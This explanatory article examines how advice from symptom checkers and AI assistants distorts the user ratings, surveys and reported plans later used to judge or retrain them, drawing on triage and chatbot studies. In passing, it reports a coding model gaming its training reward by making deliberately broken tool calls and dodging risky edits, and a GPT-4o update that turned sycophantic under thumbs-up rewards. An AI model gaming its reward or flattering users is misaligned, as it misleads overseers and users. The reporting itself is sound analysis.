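# How AI advice distorts the self-reports later used to judge or retrain it

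## How can advice spoil the evidence about its own quality?

Software now gives people advice on health, money, work and relationships. Symptom checkers take a user's symptoms and return possible causes and a recommended level of care. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models, answer almost any question in conversation. The companies that build these systems want to know whether the advice was any good, and one inexpensive way to find out is to ask users through a rating button, a follow-up question a week later or a survey. The answers are self-reports, meaning what people say about their own symptoms, intentions, actions, outcomes or satisfaction, rather than records or measurements of them. Developers use self-reports to judge a system and often to train its next version. But people answer after receiving the advice, which may have changed what they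 did, how they describe it, or whether they answer at all.

Suppose a person with chest discomfort opens a symptom checker one evening, and the app recommends rest at home. They stay home, the discomfort fades by morning, and they decide it was indigestion. When prompted to say whether the advice helped, they tap "helpful", which the developer's database records as a success.

Nobody in this story has checked the heart. The symptoms may well have come from indigestion, but they may also have come from a small heart attack, and the user's tap would be the same in either case. According to the *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026), the standard that European and American cardiology societies issue jointly with others, systematic MRI scanning finds an unrecognised heart attack in about one in five people over 70. Most of these are small, but people who have had one face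 a worse prognosis. Many of them remember symptoms when asked later, but had not thought them serious enough for urgent care.

People also make this mistake without an app. One heart attack patient in China, interviewed for *Symptom Denial and Cultural Constraints*, had felt a squeezing pain in the chest for days and "thought it was just indigestion". *Assessment of the complaints and the hospital application of patients* covered 202 patients with acute heart trouble. Of these, 111 tried to deal with it themselves before going to hospital, and 62% of those 111 rested or stretched. So an app that recommends rest will often recommend what the person was already somewhat inclined to do, which makes it even harder to tell what the advice changed.

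Self-reports can be scored the way medicine scores a sign or a test, by sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly identifies. Chest pain is sensitive for heart attack because most patients have it, but it is not specific because many other conditions cause it. Patients' own judgment that their heart is the cause is much less sensitive than the pain. *Cardiac symptom attribution and knowledge of the symptoms of acute myocardial infarction* (Birnbach, Höpner and Mikolajczyk, 2020) pooled 25 studies of 14,843 patients with a heart attack or the related condition of unstable angina, and found that only 45.1% had attributed their symptoms to the heart. That percentage is the sensitivity of the patients' judgment. The studies enrolled people who had the disease, so they can't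 provide a specificity. They also left out anyone who stayed home and was never diagnosed, so the true sensitivity is probably lower.

An invented example shows what this does to a feedback button. Suppose the app advises 1,000 people with chest discomfort to rest, and 20 of them are having a heart attack. Ten of the 20 suspect their heart, ignore the app, go to hospital and never open it again. The other ten stay home and blame their stomach. If 30% of everyone who stayed home taps "helpful" and the rest tap nothing, the developer collects 297 taps, 294 from people for whom rest was fine and 3 from people with a heart attack. As a test of whether rest was safe advice, the tap has a sensitivity of 30% (294 of 980) and a specificity of 85% (17 of the 20 badly advised people did not tap). The developer can calculate an approval rate, which is 100% because nobody gave negative feedback, but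 cannot calculate the sensitivity or specificity. Both require a reference outcome, the best available independent measure of what happened, which here means blood tests or scans.

### The loop

The steps in the chest pain case form a circle:

advice → action → report → evaluation → retraining → new advice

After the system gives advice, the person may or may not act on it, and may or may not report something later. The developer adds up the reports to decide whether the system works. The same feedback data (ratings, follow-up answers and recorded outcomes from users) then helps to train the next version, which advises the next person with chest discomfort. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes much the same cycle for predictive models in general, in which the prediction changes the environment, the environment produces new data, and the developer retrains the model on that data.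 *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) points out that an outcome influenced by a system closes a loop only if someone reuses it, for instance as training or validation data. A developer that discards its ratings therefore has no loop, but it also has no evidence of whether the system works.

User responses to an AI system can quickly feed back into its training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how this works for Composer, a coding assistant from the company Cursor. Cursor gives users a version of the model, turns their responses into a reward score, adjusts the model, checks that it has not got worse on a set of tests, and releases the result, as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues argue that live users are a safeguard, since people trying to get work done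 are less forgiving than a simulated test. This is a fair point for code, because a programmer can usually see whether an edit works, and one of Cursor's measures is whether the edit stays in the codebase. But users can correct a system only where they can see it fail, and the person with chest discomfort has nothing comparable to look at.

### State, reporting and selection effects

A **state effect** occurs when advice changes the thing that people report on. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which a model warns that a patient with sepsis will soon have dangerously low blood pressure, doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the pressure does not drop. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) notes that if a traffic service predicts that a route will be clear, drivers switch to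 it and it fills up.

A **reporting effect** occurs when advice changes what people say about a thing without changing the thing itself. If two people have the same tightness in the chest and one has just read a paragraph about indigestion, that person is more likely to report "a bit of heartburn" the next day. Pagan and colleagues give a similar example from outside medicine, the time a person spends looking at an item in a news feed. A developer reads that time as interest, but it depends on what the feed showed, even if the person's interests have not changed. The developer's mistake is the same, although the two cases are only roughly comparable because viewing time is behaviour rather than a statement.

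A **selection effect** is a change in who reports or whose outcomes are recorded. Someone who follows advice to stay home doesn't get a hospital blood test, so a missed heart attack may never be recorded. Pagan and colleagues describe how this can happen with speech recognition. The system works worse for people with non-native accents, so some of them stop using it, and the developer then gets training data mainly from people it already served well. The gap is hard to notice because the users whose data would show it have left.

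While training its coding assistant, Composer, Cursor twice found that the model's own output determined which of its failures entered the data. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid "tool call", a request to read a file or run a command. Because discarded examples never earned a negative reward, training pushed the model towards making deliberately broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later the model drifted towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written.

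Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on the subject and distinguish five kinds of loop, according to what a decision feeds back into: the person's actual characteristics, the outcome, the observed features, who enters the population, or which cases enter the training set. These fall roughly under the three effects above. Several can occur at once, and in the chest pain case a single tap may combine all three effects.

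State effects need separate handling because they occur even when nobody makes a mistake. In the sepsis example, every entry in the chart is correct. The model forecast low blood pressure and the patient did not have it. But someone who later compares forecasts with outcomes will conclude that the model exaggerates risk, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that the models that prompt the most successful treatment may look the least accurate. They also describe the opposite case, in which a model puts the survival chance of certain transplant patients with lung failure below 10%, so the hospital does not offer them ECMO (a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body). The patients die, and the forecast looks right. Both examples are illustrations rather than measured cases, but the reasoning does not depend on their details.

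Let Y₁ be what happens to a person who gets the advice, and Y₀ what would have happened to the same person without it. The effect of the advice is Y₁ − Y₀. The person experiences only Y₁, so even a perfectly honest and accurate report gives Y₁ but not Y₀. Our chest pain patient felt better by morning. Without the app, they might have felt better anyway, or they might have called a doctor, who would have found a blocked artery.

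A forecast coming true also doesn't show that it did any good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a result from the 1950s, proved by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, by Herbert Simon. Let ŷ be a published forecast of some quantity between 0 and 1, and R(ŷ) the outcome once people have heard it. If R is continuous, at least one forecast will come true after publication, so that ŷ = R(ŷ). This is because the graph of R runs unbroken from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. The theorem guarantees only that they agree, and the outcome may still be terrible. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* applies this point to medicine and characterises exactly which models keep their measured performance after deployment while harming patients. It also finds that a fall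 in a model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that using it did some good.

### What developers ask people to report

AI products routinely ask users for feedback. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) catalogued 32 products with generative AI features that did so, from ChatGPT and Gemini to shopping assistants. They describe this feedback as part of how providers monitor and refine their systems. Symptom checkers also collect other kinds of feedback. The table pairs each kind of self-report with the effect that most obviously threatens it. How much damage these effects do in practice is a separate empirical question.

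| Self-report | What a developer takes it to show | Main threat | How it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms typed in | The person's condition | Reporting effect | An earlier question or suggested diagnosis changes which symptoms the person mentions |
| Stated intentions ("I'll see a doctor tomorrow") | What the person will do | Reporting effect | The person has just read a recommendation and may repeat it back |
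| Follow-up surveys | What the person did and how it turned out | Selection effect | People in hospital, or people who gave up on the app, may not answer |
| Thumbs-up ratings | The quality of the answer | Selection and reporting effects | Only some users rate, and an agreeable answer can lift the rating |
| Claims of benefit ("it saved me a trip to hospital") | The difference the advice made | State effect | The person cannot observe what would have happened without the advice |

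Claims of benefit are arguably the weakest evidence in the table, though they sound like the strongest. "It saved me a trip" is a claim about Y₀, the outcome without the advice, which the speaker could not observe.

Thumbs-up ratings are numerous, but they have known defects. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated. They caution that the sample includes only people who chose to rate, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. They add that the mix of raters may shift as the product improves. If fewer users complain about basic failures, other kinds of conversation will make up a larger share of the sample, even if they have become no more common.

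Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *CharacterFlywheel* that users of Meta's social chatbots often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that came later. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they were saying thank you or good night. In the chest pain case, the most valuable line might be "does the pain spread to your arm?", but a user who followed this pattern would give the thumbs-up to the reassuring goodbye instead.

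### How ratings enter the training of an AI assistant

An assistant begins as a language model trained on a very large body of text, which developers then adjust using human feedback. In the basic version, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, called a preference model or reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the probability that people prefer an answer scoring r to one scoring r′ is eʳ / (eʳ + eʳ′). An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so raters don't need to agree on what a "seven out of ten" is. The assistant then writes many answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring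 answers more likely. The procedure doesn't check whether an answer was true or whether the advice worked, so these affect training only to the extent that raters notice and reward them.

Ratings from ordinary users can also be used in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the signal probably contributed to the model's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, and it began withdrawing the update three days after release. At Meta, trained annotators' comparisons supplied the main score, and Nie and colleagues used predicted thumbs-ups only to help choose training examples. Developers also use training data that doesn't come from human ratings. Sharma and colleagues note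 that they often add synthetic data, generated from written specifications of how the model should behave. In coding, automatic checks can replace human opinion entirely. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times more synthetic tasks than its predecessor; in one type, the model has to rebuild a feature missing from a codebase, and software tests check whether it succeeded. Such tests can't determine whether someone with chest discomfort should have stayed at home.

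## Does advice change whether people seek care?

In the chest pain example, the app advised rest and the person rested, but they might have done so anyway. To find out whether advice changes care-seeking, a researcher needs to know what people did and have a credible estimate of what they would have done without the advice. Many studies of symptom checkers have neither. They ask users what they plan to do, show them the advice, and ask again.

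### Plans before and after a symptom checker

Winn, Somai and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients’ Plans*, analysed 158,083 interactions with Buoy Health, a free symptom-checker chatbot. Buoy first asked users what level of care they intended to seek. It then asked about their symptoms, offered up to three possible explanations with a recommended level of care, and asked about their intentions again. The share of uncertain users fell from 34% to 21%. Among those who named a level of care both times, 65% stuck with it, 32% lowered the urgency and 4% raised it.

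Of the people who had a plan, 32% chose something less urgent after a few minutes with the app, but a difference between the menus offered before and after may explain some of that change. "Self-treatment" and "watch and wait" appeared only on the second menu, so someone who opened the app planning to stay in bed couldn't report that plan at the start. If that person picked "primary care" first and "watch and wait" at the end, the data would show a drop in urgency even though the plan had never changed. Winn and colleagues mention the two extra choices but don't estimate how much of the 32% they account for.

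The sample also covers only 12% of Buoy's interactions between March and December 2018, because the other 88% were unfinished or lacked one of the two answers. Winn and colleagues could not tell whether anyone went to a doctor afterwards or whether the advice was right.

### From plans to visits in Portugal

In *From Advice to Action*, Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026) included "managing at home" on both menus and also checked what people did afterwards. Their study, ESSENCE, ran from November 2023 to October 2024 in the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network. The app contains a symptom checker made by Ada Health, where several of the authors work, though a statistician at CUF audited the analysis.

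Users stated a plan, answered Ada's questions, and read a report listing likely conditions and recommended care. They then stated a plan again before the app showed links to services they could book. The researchers searched CUF's health records for a visit in the next 14 days. If they found none, they emailed the user to ask what had happened.

The study enrolled 1,470 adults, of whom 1,338 answered both questions about their plans. The reported share who revised their plan immediately was 33%, or 31% without the 30 people who were unsure both times. Uncertainty fell from 12.6% to 5.0%, as it had with Buoy, but plans did not become less urgent overall. Slightly more people moved to a more urgent plan (9.4%) than to a less urgent one (8.2%), and the share planning to manage at home stayed at 7.2%. The two apps have different users and give different advice, so the comparison can't prove that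 Buoy's menus produced its 32%, but it is roughly what one would expect if the menus contributed a lot.

The researchers learned what 721 people did. Of those who had stated a plan after the assessment, only 45% followed it. Plans stated before the assessment were about as informative. Excluding people who were unsure, 47% did what they had said before reading the report, and the same share did what they had said after reading it. Asking people for their plans only after the report, rather than before it, would therefore not have helped a developer predict their behaviour, even though nearly a third of users had changed their answer.

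Reading the report raised the share of people who planned to see a specialist from 53% to 57%. But among people whose behaviour was known, only 30% saw a specialist, though 50% had originally planned to. More people visited primary care than had planned to, 42% compared with 16%.

The booking links are a likely reason. They appeared after the second question and offered video consultations and same-day appointments in primary care. Someone who wanted a dermatologist but saw a video appointment free that afternoon might well take it, regardless of Ada's assessment of the rash. Cotte and colleagues don't know which links people viewed or clicked, and they accept that their results describe the symptom checker and booking links together, rather than the symptom checker alone.

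Three senior CUF doctors, who did not know what Ada had advised or what the patient had planned, judged which level of care each case called for. Of 382 people who did not go to an emergency department, 29.8% had an appropriate plan at the start and 64.4% ended up with appropriate care. This is the study's most impressive result, but in a largely overlapping group of 363, the share with an appropriate plan rose only from 30.0% to 35.3% after Ada's report. Most of the improvement therefore came later, after people had seen the booking links and lived with their symptoms for a while. The doctors also could not judge any of the 50 people who managed at home, the group most relevant to the chest pain case, because there were no clinical notes to read.

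Cotte and colleagues' table shows that more people went to an emergency department than had planned to, although their discussion section credits the app with reducing emergency visits. Of the 717 people with both an initial plan and known behaviour, 13.4% had planned to go and 21.2% went. Cotte and colleagues draw attention to the 37 people who planned an emergency visit and then chose something else; doctors assessed 29 of them and thought 27 had been right to stay away. Another 93 people went without having planned to.

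It would be just as wrong to conclude that the app increased emergency visits, because of who is missing:

| Stage of ESSENCE | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Received an invitation | 33,746 |
| Consented | 20,387 |
| Stated a plan and completed the assessment | 16,159 |
| Answered the questions after the assessment | 4,812 |
| Shared their report with CUF | 1,533 |
| Enrolled, after removal of test cases and duplicates | 1,470 |
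| Behaviour known | 721 |

About 2% of the people invited reached the last row. The largest proportional loss came at the questions after the assessment. Users had to click through to reach them, and about 70% did not answer. The second largest came at the request to share the report with a CUF doctor, which mainly makes sense for someone who wants to see one. As a result, 7.4% of the people enrolled had planned to manage at home, compared with 13.7% of everyone who completed an assessment.

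Nobody knows what 749 of the enrolled people did, because they had no CUF visit on record and did not answer the email. Some presumably got better, and others may have gone to a public hospital, whose records CUF cannot see. By contrast, everyone who went to CUF's own emergency department was recorded automatically. If none of the 749 went to an emergency department, the true share who did is about 10% rather than 21%. All methods of correcting for missing outcomes rest on assumptions about the people who are missing.

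Of the 55 people with known behaviour who had first planned to manage at home, only nine did. This is probably a selection effect, because many who stayed home as planned may also have ignored the email. It is hard to believe that the other 46 all changed their minds.

Cotte and colleagues report that five of the 207 people who chose less urgent care than they had planned (2.4%) later needed an emergency department, while 9.8% of those who went straight to one had to return. But the people who went straight there were probably sicker to begin with. CUF also requires a large deposit for hospital admission, so many of its patients go to public hospitals when they need to be admitted.

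ESSENCE reports that 59% of people changed their care pathway, but it had no control group, meaning a comparable set of people who did not use the tool. People's plans can change during two weeks of a minor illness without any advice from a tool, because a fever breaks, a rash spreads, or a relative who is a nurse takes a look. Cotte and colleagues say they can't tell how much would have changed anyway.

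### What callers do after talking to a nurse

Nurse triage lines, where a nurse assesses callers' symptoms and tells them how soon they need care and where to get it, have left better records. Researchers in Australia have linked records of calls to the callers' hospital and clinic records, so they don't need to ask callers what they did afterward.

*Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older* covers 11,088 calls to the healthdirect helpline about 8,406 people in New South Wales. Of callers told to go to an emergency department immediately, 68.6% went. Of those told to see a doctor within 24 hours or sooner, 64.6% did, and 77.5% of those told to look after themselves at home followed that advice. Some callers sought more care than the nurse advised. Of the 3,066 given self-care or other low-urgency advice, 7.0% went to an emergency department or hospital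 within a day. Gibson, Randall and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in *Emergency department attendance after telephone triage*, which covers all 1.04 million calls that residents of the state made over four years. In that study, 67.2% of callers complied with advice to attend an emergency department, and 6.2% attended despite low-urgency advice.

These figures describe behaviour, but they don't show whether the advice changed it. Compliance means that Y₁, what a person did after the advice, matches the advice. Compliance gives no information about Y₀, what the same person would have done without the advice. Someone who was already about to leave for the emergency department when the nurse advised going there counts as compliant. The self-care figure is especially hard to interpret, because callers counted as compliant if the records showed no care in roughly the first two days.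 That includes people who recovered, people who forgot the advice, and people who went to a hospital across the state border.

Of the callers whom nurses sent to an emergency department, 31.7% said they had originally planned to go there or call an ambulance. Even if all of them went, about 37% of the whole group also went without having named that plan. This is the best sign in the Australian data that advice changes what people do, although some of these callers may have gone because they got worse.

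The nurses could not always ask about the original intention at the start of the call, so some callers answered after hearing the advice. A caller who has just heard "go to emergency" may well say that they were going to anyway. If so, the advice changed the report of the earlier plan, and the 31.7% is too high. The measure meant to separate advice from intention would then understate the nurses' influence.

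Callers' original plans influenced what they did, whatever the nurse advised. Those who had meant to seek emergency care had 2.6 times the odds of going compared with those who had meant to look after themselves, both when the nurse told them to go and when the nurse gave low-urgency advice. Callers with heart symptoms had about four times the odds of going to emergency against low-urgency advice compared with callers with skin problems or wounds, though that estimate is imprecise. Gibson and colleagues found that hospital staff placed people who went to emergency despite low-urgency advice in the least urgent categories about as often as they placed emergency patients in general there, which suggests these people were not simply worriers.

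*Impact of telephone triage on emergency after hours GP Medicare usage* (Dunt, Wilson and colleagues, 2007) compared monthly claims for doctors' after-hours call-outs in parts of Australia that introduced telephone triage with those in a national sample elsewhere. Claims fell significantly in three of the triage areas. The comparison accounts for national trends but not for other local changes at the same time.

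### Randomised trials of telephone triage

A randomised trial estimates the missing Y₀ by using other people. If chance alone decides who gets advice, the two groups would on average have behaved alike without it, so

average effect of advice = average outcome with advice − average outcome without advice

No individual's Y₀ becomes visible, but its average does, and for judging a service this is usually enough.

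*Effects of Telephone Consultation on Safety, Service Use, Patient Satisfaction, and Workload* (Chair, Chien and colleagues, 2024) reviewed eight trials of telephone consultation with 40,002 participants in total. Six of the trials took place in British general practice, and five compared telephone consultation with usual face-to-face care. In a pooled analysis of three of those five, people who first spoke to someone by phone were 60% less likely to see a doctor in person that day (risk ratio 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.68). The trials all found a reduction, but its size varied greatly.

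The effect over the following weeks is much less clear. Three trials counted later contacts with primary care over two to four weeks and found a reduction or little change. Chair and colleagues rate the certainty of that evidence as very low. Some of the visits avoided on the first day may therefore have happened later in the week. None of the trials detected an increase in emergency visits or hospital admissions. The one trial that counted deaths was too small to show a difference.

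The 60% is a real effect on behaviour, but an app might not match it. Most of these trials involved people who rang during office hours wanting same-day care. The nurse or doctor on the phone could resolve the problem during the call or bring the patient in, so the trials measured the combined effect of persuasion and gatekeeping. An app that recommends rest can only persuade, since the user can close it and ring the surgery.

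### Language models

In a 2026 survey by the health research organisation KFF, 41% of American adults who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider (cited in *CARE-Bench*, 2026).

In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report on a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. Of those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 14% said it had led them to skip a visit to a provider. Gallup projects this to 14 million people, which seems too high. The same article estimates that 25% of adults, or about 66 million people, have ever used AI for health, and 14% of that group would be around 9 million.

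The 14% figure relies on self-reports about what would have happened without the advice, as does "it saved me a trip to hospital". In households earning under $24,000 a year, 32% of recent users said they had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor. Such a person might honestly tell Gallup that AI led them to skip a visit they were never going to make. The figure also leaves out visits that AI prompted, so it can't show whether AI reduces care-seeking overall.

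Two experiments give firmer answers to the narrower question of how advice changes people's judgment of a written case. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed each of 600 people in Germany one of 27 symptom descriptions from real patients. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then saw the advice that either Ada or ChatGPT had given on that case, and chose again.

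With Ada, the share of correct choices rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT, as it was in March 2024, accuracy barely moved, from 54.8% to 54.2%. The direction of the changes differed too:

| After seeing advice from | Lowered urgency | Kept first choice | Raised urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 16% | 73% | 11% |
| ChatGPT | 4% | 83% | 13% |

People were randomly assigned to a tool, so the difference between the rows is an effect of the advice. There was no group without advice, so the before-and-after changes within each row are weaker evidence, though a four-minute survey was too short for anyone's illness to change. The effect of AI advice on urgency depended on the tool. After Ada's advice, the share of self-treatable cases that people recognised correctly rose from 13% to 37%, while after ChatGPT's it fell from 16% to 8%. Most people kept their first answer, even when it was wrong.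 Of 170 people who started with the wrong choice and then saw correct advice from Ada, 63 switched to the right one.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK one of ten medical scenarios, ranging from a cold to a brain haemorrhage, and told them to act as though it had happened at home. They randomly assigned participants to use a model from OpenAI, Meta or Cohere, or any source they liked. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the models did much worse. They named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than people using their own sources. Small differences in what participants typed, such as whether a headache had started "suddenly",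 could change the model's answer completely.

The models are old by now. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, already cite the result from a 2025 version of the paper, and their own work suggests that part of the problem lies in how the chatbot runs the conversation. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini. Versions that interviewed the user before offering a diagnosis were 28% more accurate than one that let the user lead. But they didn't measure whether users sought care, and they checked accuracy against diagnoses that users reported, which only 1,228 did.

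Newer systems still make mistakes that would be dangerous if people acted on them. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that OpenAI's health tool, launched in January 2026, recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergency cases. Such tests don't involve patients, so they don't show how many people would follow the advice. In both experiments with lay people, participants judged symptoms they did not have, so they weren't frightened and could choose "go to hospital" on a survey without having to find a babysitter or pay for parking.

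### Real patients, a chatbot and hospital records

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems. They randomised 12,498 online appointments at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in the summer of 2025. For half of the appointments, the patient received a link to a medical chatbot right after booking, about a day before the visit. The researchers took the outcomes from hospital records.

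Patients with the link were as likely to turn up as patients without it, and no less likely to buy their medication or complete their tests. But the share of visits ending in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from a base of 87%, and the share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from a base of 23%. Both changes match the chatbot's advice. When it brought up testing, it recommended testing without any caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics.

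Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, which dilutes the averages. If the link affected nobody who left it unopened, the effect on those who used the chatbot is the effect of the offer divided by the share who took it up:

4.6 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 27 percentage points fewer prescriptions

That is a large effect for one short conversation, but it applies to the kind of patient who opens such a link. At this hospital, those patients were more often young, male and employed.

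Chen and colleagues' closest measure of later decisions to seek care is the share of patients who returned to the hospital within two weeks. It fell by 1.2 percentage points in the group with the link, but the result is only marginally significant and disappears under a stricter analysis. The researchers don't interpret the drop as a sign of better health, since well-prepared patients may simply feel less need to come back.

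In a survey of the same patients, those with chatbot access expressed less intention to follow their doctor's advice, yet the records show no material change in whether they bought the medicine or had the tests. The survey estimates are imprecise, but a developer who had only the survey would have reported a drop in compliance that doesn't appear in the records.

Access to the chatbot may also have changed who answered the survey. Patients completed it for about 11% of visits with access and 13.5% of visits without. Because the groups were randomly assigned, a gap that size suggests a selection effect, though the survey was also slightly longer for patients with access. Other chatbot trials also rely on survey answers. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports on a trial offered to 5,960 users of the Google Health app. Participants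 who had used a visit-preparation assistant more often said they felt prepared, in a survey given straight after the conversation and before any visit.

### Which evidence concerns behaviour?

| Evidence | What the researchers measured | What they compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Winn and colleagues | Plans | The same users' plans before the advice |
| Cotte and colleagues | Plans, then behaviour from records and an email survey | The same users' plans before the advice |
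| Gibson and colleagues | Behaviour, from linked records | What the nurse advised |
| Dunt and colleagues | Doctors' call-out claims | Earlier months and a national sample |
| Raynes and Maese | People's accounts of skipped visits | People's own view of what they would have done |
| Kopka and colleagues | Choices about a written case | A randomised group that saw another tool's advice |
| Bean and colleagues | Choices about a written case | A randomised group using its own sources |
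| Chair and colleagues | Contacts with doctors | Randomised groups without telephone consultation |
| Chen and colleagues | Attendance, prescriptions and tests, from records | A randomised group without the chatbot |

Only the last four rows can show that advice caused a difference, and only the last two concern what real patients did. Those two rows support the claims that a telephone consultation reduces same-day visits to a doctor when the person on the phone can also decide who comes in, and that a chatbot can change what happens at an appointment a patient has already booked. The decision in the chest pain example comes earlier, when someone with symptoms is still deciding whether to stay home or go to the hospital. None of these trials gave some people an app's advice at that point, withheld it from others, and then looked up where they went.

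## Do people report accurately what they were told and what they did?

A service that can't look up where its users went has to ask them. Someone who answers "yes, I followed the advice" is making a claim about what the advice was and another about what they did afterwards, and either can be wrong. Telephone helplines are a good place to check because they usually keep a log or recording of what callers were told.

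### Two figures for NHS 111

NHS 111 is England's phone line for urgent health problems that are not emergencies. Call handlers without clinical qualifications work through questions on a screen and direct the caller to an ambulance, a hospital, a GP or self-care at home. *Acceptability of NHS 111 the telephone service for urgent health care* (O'Cathain, Knowles and colleagues, 2013) reports a postal survey of people who had called the line in its four pilot areas in 2011. Of those who answered the question, 86% said they had followed all of the advice, 11% some of it and 3% none. In a national survey a decade later, NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care / NHS 111 Patient Experience Survey, England* (2021), 89% said they had followed all the advice.

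In *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues (2022) used records instead of self-reports. They linked London calls from 2013 to 2017 to data from ambulances, emergency departments, urgent care centres and out-of-hours GPs, and found that callers had followed the advice in 49% of cases.

Much of the gap could come from how the London researchers had to define compliance, so it doesn't show that more than a third of callers told the survey something untrue. The researchers found the first service each caller contacted about the same complaint and checked whether it matched the advice. Their data covered GPs working nights and weekends, but the list of linked services does not include ordinary daytime practices. A caller who was told to see a GP and saw their own the next morning would therefore have no contact on record and would count as having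 ignored the advice.

This matters because 55% of the advice on record was to see a GP or another local service. Only 35% of callers given that advice complied by the researchers' definition, and another 54% had no further contact on record. Among callers given any other advice, compliance was 67%. If all of the 54% had gone to a daytime practice, overall compliance would be about 80%, not far below the survey figure. The true figure must be lower, since some of these people surely did nothing.

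For self-care advice, the same gap in the records raises measured compliance instead of lowering it. Nakubulwa and colleagues counted callers as compliant if they had no further contact on record, so someone who was told to stay home but saw a daytime GP anyway would count as compliant.

The advice was also missing from the records in two thirds of episodes, and the 49% comes from only 21% of the total. The missing records could have badly distorted the result, but the researchers' table is somewhat reassuring, because callers whose advice went unrecorded behaved much like the others. Their next contact was an emergency department in 12% of cases, compared with 11% where the advice was known, and 55% had no further contact, compared with 53%.

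Breaking the two figures down by type of advice shows where over-reporting is most plausible:

| Advice | Callers who said they fully complied (O'Cathain and colleagues) | Callers who complied according to records (Nakubulwa and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 92% | 69% |
| Go to an emergency department (the survey also included walk-in and urgent care centres) | 83% | 42% |
| See a GP (the records also included other local services) | 78% | 35% |
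| Self-care | 85% | 83% |

The gap is tiny for self-care, and the missing daytime visits could explain all of the gap for GP advice. The ambulance figures are hard to compare because the ambulance service can downgrade a request after the call, which the caller doesn't control.

The gap for emergency departments is harder to explain away, because a visit normally leaves a record. Another 7% of the London callers sent there went to an urgent care or walk-in centre instead, which the survey would have counted as compliance. Including them raises compliance only to about half, and 34% had no further contact with any of the linked services. Over-reporting probably explains some of the difference, but the two studies covered different people in different years, so subtracting 42% from 83% does not measure how much.

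Linked records can also disagree with each other. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) found that 11% of callers in Yorkshire and the Humber went to an emergency department after being advised to care for themselves or seek primary care. The London table gives about 6% for the same kinds of advice, perhaps partly because it counts only the first contact after the call.

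### Who answered, and what they remembered

Only 41% of people returned the questionnaire about the NHS 111 pilots, and their accounts of the advice didn't match the service's routine data. Of those who replied, 10% said they had been told only to look after themselves, compared with 30% in the routine data. The figures for ambulances were 20% and 11%. O'Cathain and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences between the people who replied and those who didn't.

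For that explanation to account for the gap between 30% and 10%, only about 14% of self-care callers could have replied, compared with 53% of everyone else. *An evaluation of the appropriateness of advice and healthcare contacts* (Snooks, Peconi and colleagues, 2009) describes two similar postal surveys of callers to NHS Direct Wales, an earlier nurse-led line. The researchers could look up the advice given to people who never replied, and it was nearly the same as the advice given to those who did. In the first survey, 37.4% of respondents and 37.6% of non-respondents had received home-care advice or information. So some of the English respondents may well have misremembered what they were told, unless the survey and the service classified the advice differently.

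Some people don't report the call at all. In the Welsh surveys, 14% and then 20% of respondents the service had logged as callers denied having used it. Snooks and colleagues found no pattern by age or sex. They excluded these people from the rest of the analysis, as researchers would have to in any survey that depends on people remembering the call.

### How large is the over-reporting?

*The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services* (Lake, Georgiou and colleagues, 2017) summarised ten systematic reviews. According to two of these, by Blank and colleagues and by Carrasqueiro and colleagues, compliance was only slightly higher in self-reports than in health service data. The gap in the NHS 111 figures is much larger, at 37 points.

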